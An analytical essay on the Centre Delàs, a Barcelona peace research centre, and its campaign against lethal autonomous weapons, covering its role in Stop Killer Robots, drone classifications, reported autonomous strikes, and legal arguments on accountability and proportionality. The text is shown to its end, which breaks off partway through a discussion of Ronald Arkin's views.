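# The Centre Delàs d'Estudis per la Pau on lethal autonomous weapons

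## The centre, its publications and its part in Stop Killer Robots

The Centre Delàs d'Estudis per la Pau is a peace research centre in Barcelona. It mostly studies military budgets and the arms trade, but it also campaigns for an international ban on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Heyns (2013) defined "lethal autonomous robots" in nearly the same way in *Informe del Relator Especial sobre las ejecuciones extrajudiciales, sumarias o arbitrarias*, a report to the UN Human Rights Council. Diplomats tend to call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons", and campaigners tend to call them "killer robots".

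Two pieces of law come up throughout the debate. International humanitarian law governs how wars are fought, and obliges attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians (distinction) and to hold back when the harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain (proportionality). The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW, is the United Nations treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its member states, which decide by consensus, have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade.

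According to IANSA's *Our members*, the membership list of an international network on small arms, a campaign against the arms trade that began in 1988 led to the centre's creation in 1999 within Justícia i Pau (Justice and Peace), a Catholic organisation. The centre is named after Josep Manuel Delàs, an army reserve commander who had belonged to the Unión Militar Democrática, a clandestine group of officers opposed to the Franco dictatorship. He later chaired Justícia i Pau in Girona and devoted the last part of his life to pacifist work. The centre is now independent. The International Peace Bureau's *Centre d Estudis per la Pau J M Delàs*, an entry in that federation's directory, puts its membership at 40 individuals.

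In *És una guerra?*, a booklet on jihadism and terrorism by Brunet, Gordillo and colleagues, the centre describes itself as an independent body that does research and political advocacy on the damage done by the "military economic cycle", the chain from defence budgets through research and manufacture to arms exports. Its publications fit this description. A page of *Listado de los registros* (2025), from the library of Hegoa, a Basque institute for development studies, lists ten of the centre's reports from 2014 to 2022. Five concern Spanish military spending and procurement or European arms exports, three cover border walls, North African armies and the defence policy of the Rajoy government, and only two are about a kind of weapon.

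Some of the centre's money comes from local government. The council of Sant Cugat del Vallès, a town near Barcelona, paid for a project on explosive, nuclear and lethal autonomous weapons. The provincial council of Barcelona funded another on human security and local peace plans. The centre led that project, which the Catalan human rights institute IDHC lists among its own.

Three people wrote most of the centre's important work on autonomous weapons. Tica Font, one of the centre's founders and its president in 2025, specialises in the economics of defence (budgets, the arms trade and the military industry). Pere Brunet is a retired professor of computer science at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya and a researcher at the centre. Joaquín Rodríguez Álvarez teaches in the law faculty of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. In 2022 he also coordinated the Stop Killer Robots campaign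 in Spain and was a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an academic group that helped to start the campaign.

### From armed drones to autonomous weapons

The centre came to autonomous weapons through drones with a human pilot. Calvo, Escoda and two colleagues (2014) wrote *Drones militares*, the centre's Report 23, to introduce Spanish readers to armed drones and above all to targeted killing, their most disputed use. They counted more than 70 countries with drones, most of them unarmed surveillance models of limited range. They rejected armed drones on ethical grounds, arguing that killing from 10,000 kilometres away trivialises war and makes it easier to start. They also gave a chapter to the drone business, and worried that an industry with billions invested would make it ever harder to turn back.

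That report mentions autonomy only in passing. It raises the question of who is responsible for a bombing carried out without direct human intervention, and it predicts that future wars will favour whoever owns the best drones and other weapons that are in some sense autonomous, but it develops neither point. Font went a little further in another early text, *Nuevas formas de guerra y control*, which mentions "lethal autonomous robots" able to select and attack targets without human intervention. The term is the UN rapporteur's and the definition is very nearly his, so the centre used outside vocabulary on this subject from the start.

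The main text is Report 39, *Nuevas armas contra la ética y las personas* ("New weapons against ethics and people"), published in 2019. It covers armed and autonomous drones and was written by Rodríguez Álvarez, Xavier Mojal, Font and Brunet, none of whom had worked on the 2014 report. Later articles by Font and by Rodríguez Álvarez cite it. A booklet for the general public, *Robots asesinos, 18 preguntas y respuestas* ("Killer robots, 18 questions and answers"), followed in 2021.

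After that, the centre published largely in journals. *La sociedad civil ante el desafío del armamento letal autónomo* (Rodríguez Álvarez, 2022) gives a history of the international campaign and a short list of legal, ethical and technical reasons for a ban. It appeared in *Papeles*, a quarterly on ecology and social questions. In November of that year the centre published Report 57, *La necesidad y la posibilidad de prohibir las armas explosivas*, by Farrés, Brunet and colleagues. The Sant Cugat grant funded this report, which covers old and new explosive weapons and how far precision satisfies humanitarian law. *Inteligencia artificial y armas autonomas* (Font Gregori, 2023), also in *Papeles*, is the centre's fullest treatment of the law and ethics of autonomous weapons (Font signs there with both surnames).

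Brunet wrote for readers interested in science. Brunet Crosa's *Els sistemes tecnològics a les guerres i als conflictes actuals* is a survey in Catalan of military robots, automatic weapons, drones and cyberwar, with some ethical reflections and proposals at the end. *Science, new technologies and armed conflict* (Brunet, 2025) covers related topics in English and was written for an issue of the journal *Mètode* on "science without a conscience".

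The most recent text, a 2025 report for politicians and officials, argues for a binding treaty. Rodríguez Álvarez and Roser Martínez Quirante, his colleague in the law faculty, produced it with the centre.

### How Stop Killer Robots began

Stop Killer Robots is the international coalition of civil society groups seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons. Rodríguez Álvarez traces it to 2007, when the computer scientist Noel Sharkey warned in *The Guardian* that robot wars were already a reality. In the same year, the British group Landmine Action publicly supported a treaty against machines that choose their own targets. Sharkey founded ICRAC with Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow in 2009.

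In its first public statement, the committee called for a ban on autonomous weapons. It also proposed limits on the range and armament of human-controlled unmanned systems, a ban on arming any unmanned system with nuclear weapons, and a ban on robotic weapons in space.

The topic reached the United Nations in 2010 through a report by Philip Alston, the rapporteur on extrajudicial executions before Heyns. The Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams called for a ban the following year. On 19 October 2012, representatives of seven organisations met in New York and agreed to run a joint campaign. *Inteligencia artificial y armas letales autonomas* (2018), by Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez, contains a first-hand recollection of that period and names the Nobel Women's Initiative, Human Rights Watch, Article 36, ICRAC, Mines Action Canada and Pugwash among the seven. The Dutch peace organisation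 PAX also considers itself a co-founder.

Many of these people knew one another from the campaign against landmines, and the New York meeting coincided with an anniversary of that movement. They adopted only one of ICRAC's four prohibitions and limits, a preventive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. In November, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which made the public case for a ban. The Stop Killer Robots campaign launched in London on 22 April 2013. Five weeks later, Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council, where twenty states spoke on the subject for the first time.

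Rodríguez Álvarez gave the coalition's size in 2022 as more than 180 organisations in 66 countries. By the end of 2025 it had 301 organisations in 76 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The coalition now has its own secretariat in Geneva, and in 2025 it widened its remit to include software that helps soldiers find targets, even where a human still gives the order.

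Stop Killer Robots has a modest budget. From August 2025, when it began to operate as an independent Swiss association, to the end of the year, it took in about 1.2 million Swiss francs and spent 68,351 on support for national programmes, or some 227 francs per member if spread evenly. Groups like the Centre Delàs presumably have to find most of their own money, which would explain the town council's funding. The centre is not on the nine-member steering committee that sets the coalition's strategy and guides its policy.

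### The campaign in Spain

The coalition introduced itself at the Círculo de Bellas Artes in Madrid on the evening of 11 March 2019. According to ICRAC's programme, *Presentación de la Campaña Stop Killer Robots*, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez spent the first half hour on their book. Five organisations then presented the campaign together: ICRAC and four Spanish peace groups or institutes (the Centre Delàs, FundiPau, CEIPAZ and DEMOSPAZ). The evening ended with an open discussion on artificial intelligence.

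The text on the programme presents the international campaign's case in Spanish. It describes weapons that would choose and fire at targets on their own, warns of a robotic arms race, and calls for a broad preventive ban through a treaty and national laws. Its central moral claim is that giving machines the power to decide who lives and dies on the battlefield is an unacceptable use of technology. Font says almost the same in *Tica Font*, an interview for Xarxanet, a Catalan portal for voluntary organisations: "technology cannot decide who lives and who dies".

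In another borrowing of this kind, Rodríguez Álvarez calls autonomous weapons the third revolution in warfare after gunpowder and the atomic bomb in his 2022 article. PAX's handbook for students, available in Spanish as Gernika Gogoratuz's *Salva a tu universidad de los robots asesinos*, uses the same phrase.

The centre's position does not fully match the coalition's. The coalition's current mission statement refers to a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" these weapons, but Rodríguez Álvarez warned in 2022 that rules for their use would amount to accepting that they exist.

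The centre in turn supplies the campaign with material that a secretariat in Geneva could hardly produce itself. Rodríguez Álvarez writes that the campaign's work in Spain would have been impossible without the peace and human rights groups, and he names the Centre Delàs first. The others include the Basque peace centre Gernika Gogoratuz, the Spanish sections of Amnesty International and of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, and academics from several universities. Together they have organised lectures, seminars and university classes, and made videos, reports, books and infographics. Some of this material is on the centre's website. The PAX handbook recommends one of these books, by Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez, to its Spanish readers.

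Font's interview is the best account of what the centre does. The centre takes part in the international debates. At home it tries to make people feel they must take a position on autonomous weapons, and in universities it mainly targets law and computer engineering faculties. Targeting engineers makes sense because their field produces the technology. In its handbook, PAX tells students how KAIST, a South Korean technical university, announced a joint project with an arms manufacturer and was then pushed by an academic boycott in 2018 to promise publicly not to develop killer robots.

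The centre also lobbies. Font mentions occasional sessions with some members of the Spanish parliament's defence committee, and efforts to maintain a relationship with the ambassador who handles the issue for Spain. The stated purpose of these contacts is to show the government that there is opposition in Spanish society.

It is hard to say whether any of this has moved Spanish policy. In its report for 2025, the coalition says that Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez met the defence minister, Margarita Robles, and that the treaty report made with the centre went to parliamentarians and officials. It says this distribution got the campaign's positions "integrated into policy considerations", but names no vote, speech or document that changed as a result. The coalition is reporting on its own work, and it documents only access to politicians and officials. It also counts 41 parliamentarians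 from eight countries who signed the campaign's pledge during the year, none of them from Spain. In September 2025 Spain and 41 other states declared themselves ready to move towards negotiations, but France, Germany and Italy were among them, so it is difficult to credit Spain's position to a small centre in Barcelona.

In the interview, Font says that ten years of international debate have produced only an admission that the topic needs reflection. She also says that Spanish society is unaware of the problem, and that young people in particular are too fascinated by technology to think about it. This seems at odds with the Ipsos surveys Rodríguez Álvarez cites, which found overwhelming majorities for a ban in several countries. Both can be right if people object to autonomous weapons when a pollster asks but otherwise don't think about them. Font's strategy fits that reading, since she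 argues that governments follow opinion polls and ignore issues that scandalise nobody.

She sees a second route in the countries that buy weapons technology but will never develop it. If enough of them acted together in the UN General Assembly, they could put pressure on the producers. Her model is the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which such countries achieved without the West. She acknowledges that no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

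## Which weapons count as autonomous, and why their errors matter: Report 39 and Pere Brunet's articles

Anyone who wants a treaty on autonomous weapons has to say which weapons it would cover. The centre's answer comes from Report 39 and from later articles by Pere Brunet, who co-wrote the report. His *Componentes tecnológicos de la nueva militarización* (2022) contains the fullest classification of drones. His *Science without a conscience. Technology at war's service* (2025), an English article for *Mètode*, adds military artificial intelligence and the war in Gaza.

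In these articles Brunet credits Report 39 with the idea that new weapons make wars asymmetrical, because the attacker risks almost nobody. He also takes from it the American peace activist Medea Benjamin's point that operators who see the enemy only through a distant camera have a weaker sense of the damage they do. He cites the report for a 2018 forecast by Zeng Yi, an executive at a large Chinese arms company, that lethal autonomous weapons would be common by 2025.

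### Five kinds of drone

Brunet separates automatic weapons from autonomous ones. An automatic weapon performs predictable, programmed tasks. Examples include air defences that fire at incoming missiles faster than a person could react, and sentry guns on borders such as the one between the two Koreas. An autonomous weapon can act unpredictably, depending on the circumstances and outside human control.

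The sentry gun fits this scheme badly. By Brunet's own description it detects people moving and can shoot, with or without supervision. An unsupervised one attacks people with no human decision, which is what campaigners object to, however simple its program. (Font Gregori puts the line elsewhere, describing weapons that compare what their sensors detect with a stored "target profile".)

Brunet then sorts military drones into five kinds:

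- A remotely controlled drone stays in constant contact with an operator, who picks the target and orders the attack. The drone may follow the target by itself once the operator has identified it.
- A loitering drone receives an area instead of a target. It wanders over the area collecting information, and an armed one can attack what it finds there.
- A swarm consists of tens, hundreds or thousands of small drones that coordinate by communicating with one another. If some of them crash, the rest can carry on with the task.
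- A semi-autonomous drone finds potential targets and works out whether to attack one. It reports this to an operator, who has a limited time to accept or reject the proposal.
- An autonomous drone does the same without consulting anyone.

In this list, "loitering" and "swarm" describe how drones fly, while the other three labels describe who decides on an attack. Brunet notes that an armed loitering drone will also be remotely controlled, semi-autonomous or autonomous. Only who decides matters for a ban, and Brunet describes this with the standard "loop" terms. With a human in the loop, a person decides on each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine proposes an attack and a person can intervene for a limited time. With humans out of the loop, nobody takes part.

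Brunet's articles, however, use "on the loop" in two different senses without distinguishing them. In the text of *Science without a conscience*, operators must approve an attack before the system carries it out. In the caption to one of its tables, they can stop an attack for a limited time. If the operator looks away or the radio link fails, a drone that needs approval does not attack, but one that only allows a veto does. If the time limit is a few seconds, the second drone is hard to distinguish from an autonomous one in practice, so a treaty that accepted "on the loop" weapons without saying which sort it meant would leave a large gap.

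### The Harop and its two modes

Brunet distinguishes constructive autonomy from autonomy of use. A weapon has constructive autonomy, an idea Brunet credits to Report 39, if it can attack on its own, even if its owners always direct it remotely. It has autonomy of use once the people who deploy it decide to let it attack without human intervention. Brunet's example is the Harop, an Israeli loitering drone that can work under an operator's control or by itself, depending on which software the user activates.

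This complicates drafting a ban. If the treaty bans only autonomy of use, one Harop could be lawful and an identical one illegal, and an inspector could not tell them apart by looking. States would keep the hardware and promise not to choose the autonomous mode. That promise would be easiest to break during a war, when enemy jamming cuts the link to the operator and only the autonomous mode still works.

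A ban on constructive autonomy would avoid this problem, because no state could own the Harop. But it would also cover many weapons that people now control. Bode and Watts, in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, found that most existing loitering munitions have a human operator who authorises strikes on targets the system has designated. They still think building autonomous functions into these weapons has set worrying precedents.

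Brunet doesn't clearly choose between the two. In *Science without a conscience*, a system with constructive autonomy becomes a lethal autonomous weapon only when it operates out of the loop. Yet in 2022 Brunet called for a ban on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when someone uses it that way, there is nothing to ban at the development stage. A ban on development therefore makes sense only if it covers any weapon capable of operating out of the loop, including Harop.

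In the same passage Brunet also asks for bans on robotic weapons in space and on unmanned systems with nuclear weapons. In all, he makes three of ICRAC's four original demands.

### The argument from error

Brunet's technical case against autonomous weapons begins with how engineers build them. Most designs rely on a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable parameters. Engineers train the network by adjusting these parameters until its outputs fit a huge number of examples. They then install the trained network on a much smaller computer, such as one inside a drone, where it processes camera images and flags, for example, people who might be suspects.

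Such a network has fitted patterns in its training data and does not understand the scene in front of it. Brunet concludes that it is guaranteed to have a non-negligible probability of error. Its failures are also hard to trace, because no single parameter corresponds to a rule that someone could find and correct. The results therefore remain unexplainable, and Brunet adds in *Science without a conscience* that it becomes enormously difficult to hold anyone to account. For these reasons, he holds that AI should never run a critical application without human supervision. Weapons are critical applications because their errors kill people.

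The premises are reasonable. A program that classifies camera images in a war zone will certainly make some mistakes. But the conclusion doesn't follow from this alone, because soldiers and older weapons also make errors. In the same article, Brunet gives the example of laser-guided bombs. Engineers measure a bomb's accuracy by its "circular error probability", the radius of the circle around a target within which half of the projectiles aimed at it will land. Brunet puts this at 6 to 30 metres for laser-guided bombs, so half of them land further away than that, even though a human operator points the laser at the target.

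A bomb that misses and a program that picks the wrong person fail in different ways, but both can kill civilians. If any error rate above zero were enough to rule out a weapon, laser-guided bombs would have to be banned too. Brunet might welcome that, since the 2022 article presents a ban on autonomous weapons as a step towards general demilitarisation, but most of the governments that would have to sign a treaty would not.

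So the argument from error needs a comparison between machines and soldiers. If a force makes *n* attacks and a fraction *e* of them hit the wrong people, it makes *n* × *e* wrongful attacks. If a machine has a lower *e* than soldiers in the same situation, the argument favours the machine. Some experts believe that autonomous weapons are safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), though the International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes such weapons.

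The number of attacks may also change. A machine that errs half as often per attack as soldiers do, but attacks ten times as often, will make five times as many wrongful attacks. Brunet gives good reasons to expect more attacks: robotic weapons cost less and put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, which makes it easier to start a fight, and opposing systems may react to each other faster than people can follow. These points support the argument better than the observation that error rates never reach zero.

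A premise about responsibility could also complete the argument. A court can ask a soldier who shot the wrong person what they saw and why they fired. If nobody can answer for a machine's mistakes, the machine might be unacceptable even if its error rate is lower than a soldier's. Font develops this legal and moral claim.

The "black box" problem does not settle the matter without a premise like this. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have measured how often they help and harm. War has no equivalent of these trials, because the enemy uses camouflage and changes tactics, training images from one front may not resemble the next, and often nobody establishes who the dead were. A manufacturer can measure an error rate on a test range but has little idea whether it will be the same in combat. Brunet would have a stronger case if he said that nobody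 knows the error rate in combat and that there is no good way to find out.

One of Brunet's statistics is much weaker. *Science without a conscience* puts civilians at 60 to 75% of casualties in the Second World War and 90% in more recent conflicts, and links the rise to new robotic weapons. Scholars have disputed the 90% figure for years. In 2010 Adam Roberts, a specialist in international relations, traced it to sources that included a 1991 Uppsala University study, which had counted people driven from their homes together with the dead. The proportion also varies a great deal between wars. The figure was already circulating in the early 1990s, before armies had many armed drones, so it can't be evidence of the drones' effects.

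### Automation bias

Brunet's remedy for machine error is human supervision, but people tend to accept a machine's suggestion without checking whether it is plausible, which is known as automation bias. Brunet sees this as a problem with every drone that has an operator. Camera and communication faults can distort what the operator sees, and an operator who trusts the screen will then make the wrong decision.

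During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its crew of two, and on 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot system had misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Automation bias was probably not the only cause, because the Tornado's identification signal also seems to have failed. In the centre's terms, the Patriot is an automatic weapon, which follows fixed rules and has human operators, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied to it.

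The other case is Lavender, a program that the Israeli military used in Gaza to list suspected militants. Yuval Abraham revealed it in April 2024 in an investigation for +972, an Israeli and Palestinian magazine. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 based on how many characteristics they matched, and those with high scores became potential targets. At one point the list reportedly contained as many as 37,000 people.

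Longreads (2024) quotes the central passage of Abraham's investigation. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. They knew that the system made errors in roughly 10% of cases.

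A 10 per cent error rate among the 37,000 people on Lavender's list means that 3,700 were wrongly marked. The rate almost certainly refers to people on the list, because if Lavender had wrongly marked a tenth of everyone it scored, in a territory of more than two million people, the list would have had some 200,000 names. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

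The 3,700 are people marked by mistake, and nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. Brunet made the same calculation and concluded that all of them died, which goes beyond the evidence. But the figure leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on a marked person. It also depends on statements by unnamed intelligence officers, which Fortune could not verify.

*Israel's lethal AI*, by Nover, points out that the Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists. According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military replied that the computer's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. Abraham's sources also describe humans authorising each bombing, but they disagree with the military about how much thought went into each decision.

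In *Science without a conscience*, Brunet attributes many of the civilian deaths in Gaza to automation bias. That explains only part of what the officers described, because a biased operator trusts a machine too much, while these officers knew that the system was wrong about one time in ten and had permission to go ahead anyway. Checking whether the target was a man could not show whether he was a militant. Brunet quotes one intelligence officer as saying that "you don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people". This sounds more like a policy about acceptable errors than a lapse of attention, and better training against automation bias would not change it.

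Brunet classes Lavender as an "on the loop" system. But it only produced a list, and officers had to order every strike, so by Brunet's own definitions it was closer to "in the loop", the category with the most human control. A ban on weapons that attack without a human decision would not cover it. To cover cases like this, a treaty would have to specify how much time and information the person who decides must have.

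### Autonomous attacks on the battlefield

Zeng Yi's forecast for 2025 was premature. By the summer of 2026, few attacks by fully autonomous weapons had been reported, and most of the evidence for them came from a manufacturer or from one side in a war.

The earliest widely discussed case is from Libya. In 2021 UN investigators reported on the Kargu, a small, explosive-carrying Turkish drone that a soldier normally controls remotely. According to PAX, the UN report describes Kargus programmed to attack targets without contact with the operator. That shows constructive autonomy and suggests that someone chose to use it, but does not establish that a Kargu selected and killed a person unaided.

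The next case is a Ukrainian test that became public in June 2026. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports the account of Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. He said the company's quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched on an AI mode called "Terminator", which was meant to find and attack any target in a set area. Drones with human pilots then inspected the result and, by his account, found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) places the test near Bakhmut and presents the story as the manufacturer's claim.

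The account may be unreliable, since the company sells drones and nobody saw the moment of the attack. Even if it is accurate, the test did not measure error. The drones were told to attack anything in the area, so the result does not show whether they could tell a soldier from a civilian. InternetUA also notes that it is unclear how well they chose targets compared with human pilots, and the argument from error depends on that comparison. The one-off test does not seem to reflect normal practice either, since a Ukrainian commander said that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions.

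The evidence is better for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when a drone killed three people near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes it as the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and several others. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that they believe they can prove Russia lets AI choose the final target. Both outlets relied on the same *New York Times* article. The investigators work for a country at war with Russia, but they at least had physical evidence.

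The three deaths only partly fit Brunet's account of error. The drone was apparently heading for the petrol station when it crashed into a wall, and Tu.no says the debris killed the three civilians. They died because the drone missed its target, which can also happen with a laser-guided bomb. Whether a petrol station was a legitimate target is a separate question, and if the investigators are right, no human considered it before the attack.

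The wreckage is also evidence of how easily these weapons will spread. The drone, a small winged model called the Molniya, carried a minicomputer made by the American company Nvidia. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Nvidia does not sell the part in Russia, but buyers can find it on resale markets. In 2022 Brunet warned that civilian components would blur the line between civil and military technology, and that small countries and armed groups would learn to turn commercial drones into weapons. Brunet was writing about drones in general, but the warning now seems to apply to autonomous targeting too, at least for a buyer with Russia's resources.

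## Whether a machine may decide to kill: Tica Font's legal and ethical argument

Brunet's argument from error does not establish why a machine's mistakes would be worse than a soldier's. Tica Font gives some reasons in *Inteligencia artificial y armas autónomas*. She tests autonomous weapons against existing law on responsibility, distinction and proportionality, then turns to ethics and politics.

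### Learned models and fixed rules

Like Brunet, Font separates automatic weapons from autonomous ones, but she bases the distinction on whether their software follows fixed rules or uses a model learned from data. A sentry gun, which she counts as automatic, distinguishes a person from an animal by height, body shape or speed. If it makes a mistake, an engineer can find the faulty parameter and correct it. Nobody can do that with the neural network in an autonomous weapon. Font compares such a network to machine translation. People who use a translation program check the text and take responsibility for it, but nobody checks an autonomous weapon's output before it attacks.

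She divides an attack into five tasks, which match the first five steps of what the American military calls the "kill chain":

- Find: search for potential targets and list them.
- Fix: select one of them.
- Track: keep the target located, and follow it if it moves.
- Target: decide to attack.
- Engage: carry out the attack.

Font considers fixing and targeting the critical tasks, and says that soldiers perform both in all traditional systems. Together they determine who will be attacked and whether the attack goes ahead. Font's list of tasks describes Lavender better than the "loop" terms do, because the program did the finding and most of the fixing, while officers kept the decision to attack. The list also helps with newer equipment, such as the Bullfrog, which JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) discusses. The Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps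 selected in July 2026, detects drones, tracks them and automatically aims firearms at them. Whether it is autonomous depends on whether a person or the machine picks the drone and decides to fire.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons differently. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it includes any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after activation, however simple the technology. This covers mines, some missile defences and some loitering munitions, and would also cover a sentry gun that fires by itself.

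Font's narrower definition is a problem for her argument because it leaves out weapons to which most of her legal objections also apply. A rule-based sentry gun, for example, is no better than a neural network at telling a shepherd from a fighter, and probably worse. She needs a definition close to the ICRC's, which her legal section already uses.

### Who answers for a wrongful death

After an unlawful attack, investigators usually look at the person who fired and the commander who gave the order. Font asks who will explain why if an autonomous weapon hits a market or a school. It could be the programmer, the manufacturer, the officer in charge or a politician. Nobody can put the weapon on trial. "What punishment do you give to a machine?" she says in the Xarxanet interview. The officer is the obvious candidate, but Font expects officers to escape liability unless someone can prove recklessness.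 The victims would then lose their rights to truth, justice and reparation.

An analysis by GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, explains why it is hard to hold any one party responsible. Programmers can't predict how a learning system will develop in use, commanders don't understand its internal workings, and manufacturers may know little about the operations where it is deployed.

One possible remedy is command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Heyns suggested in 2013 that states might have to change the doctrine to cover robots. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) finds it a poor fit, because an operator often could not foresee what the machine would do and could not punish it afterwards. Spadaro's more basic objection, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*,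 is that the doctrine presupposes a relationship between people, which control of a weapon is not. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, would adapt command responsibility and the rules on accessories to AI. The lawyer Paola Gaeta, whose proposal appears in Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), would treat the weapon as an unwitting intermediary through which a person commits a crime, provided that the person had enough control and foresaw the likely outcome.

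A simpler approach is to treat the commander who activates the weapon as the attacker. The ICRC holds that each strike is an attack that begins at activation, and that the commander must ensure beforehand that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. Anyone who activates a weapon without sufficiently understanding its effects breaks the ban on indiscriminate attacks. If that is right, an officer can't plead ignorance of what the weapon would hit, because activating it without that knowledge was itself a violation.

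This closes part of the gap, but it doesn't guarantee a conviction, since war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. It also doesn't cover an officer who took reasonable care but whose weapon killed the wrong people. But a soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake doesn't commit a war crime either. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller compares human and machine mistakes to challenge the whole idea of an accountability gap, according to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to him. The comparison shows that blameless killing already happens, but more of it could still be harmful, and an army that moved attacks from soldiers to machines might end up with many more deaths for which no court could convict anyone.

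Font probably overstates what the victims would lose. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* points out that the law of state responsibility still applies to autonomous weapons. Compensation doesn't require a guilty individual, and Heyns mentions that some states in the NATO-led force in Afghanistan paid for civilian deaths even where there had been no serious violation. He also suggests requiring autonomous weapons to record their operations, which could give families more of the truth than they usually get from soldiers. A recording would show what the weapon attacked, but not necessarily why. Families might also have to sue in a foreign country, and Human Rights Watch notes that American courts generally don't hold defence contractors liable for harm their products cause. The loss of criminal justice would be the hardest to remedy.

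### Shepherds, surrender and proportionality

Font illustrates the principle of distinction with the example of a Pashtun shepherd carrying a Kalashnikov. An autonomous weapon would have to tell him from an armed member of the Taliban, and a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy. It would also have to recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, whom it is illegal to attack. All this depends on reading intentions, which Font thinks is difficult or impossible for a machine.

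Surrender is hard for a machine to recognize, the ICRC explains, because a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder the rifle and fire. There is also no agreed signal for surrender. France and Belgium take a white flag to mean surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a wish to negotiate. A swarm that kept striking people who had surrendered could even violate the old rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors.

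These examples all concern attacks on people. An enemy warship or radar is a military target by its nature, and will almost certainly still be one when the weapon strikes. But a lorry that soldiers have borrowed is a target only while they are using it, and fleeing civilians may be driving an identical one. Heyns thought a weapon that only returned fire on a conventional battlefield might comply with the law. So the argument from distinction supports banning autonomous attacks on people, and on objects that are only sometimes military, but it doesn't show that every autonomous weapon is indiscriminate.

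Proportionality requires a value judgement. Font cites the legal scholar Markus Wagner, who argues that this judgement depends on the values of whoever makes it, and she concludes that no consensus is possible on how many civilian deaths are "excessive". She doubts that an algorithm could make such a judgement.

Font's statement of the proportionality rule matches the Spanish version of Heyns's report almost word for word, but mistakenly changes the military advantage "anticipated" from an attack to the advantage "obtained". Under the law, commanders are judged on what they could expect beforehand. The difference matters for autonomous weapons because whoever activates one must weigh harm and advantage without knowing which target it will strike, or when. Some experts cited by Heyns would leave proportionality judgements to commanders and other tasks to the robot. That could work over a small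 area for a short time, but the commander's original judgement becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates.

The lack of an agreed measure is also a problem for Font's argument. If there is no right answer, no one can show that a machine gets it wrong more often than a person. Courts deal with this by asking whether a reasonable commander could have made the same decision. Her argument would be stronger if she said that the law requires someone to make the judgement and answer for it, even when reasonable people would disagree.

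Font doesn't mention the legal review in which states should apply these tests before they use a weapon in combat. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC, the reviewers must be able to understand and predict how the weapon works. An opaque neural network ought to fail such a review, and a weapon that keeps learning needs a new review whenever the way it selects targets changes.

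In principle, then, Article 36 already does much of what Font wants. But it relies on states to review their own weapons in good faith, and they don't have to publish the results. States also disagree about what existing law requires, which helps explain why Font calls for a treaty against weapons she already considers illegal.

### Fear, anger and compassion

Font also discusses the claim that machines might obey the law better than soldiers do. Its best-known defender is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army helped to fund. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin starts from the fact that soldiers keep committing war crimes despite better laws and training. In his view, humans are the weakest point in the chain of decisions that leads to a killing.

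A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of its target. It feels no anger or fear, and Arkin expects that it will eventually have better sensors than people and combine information from more sources. It also need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin's example is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's systems showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

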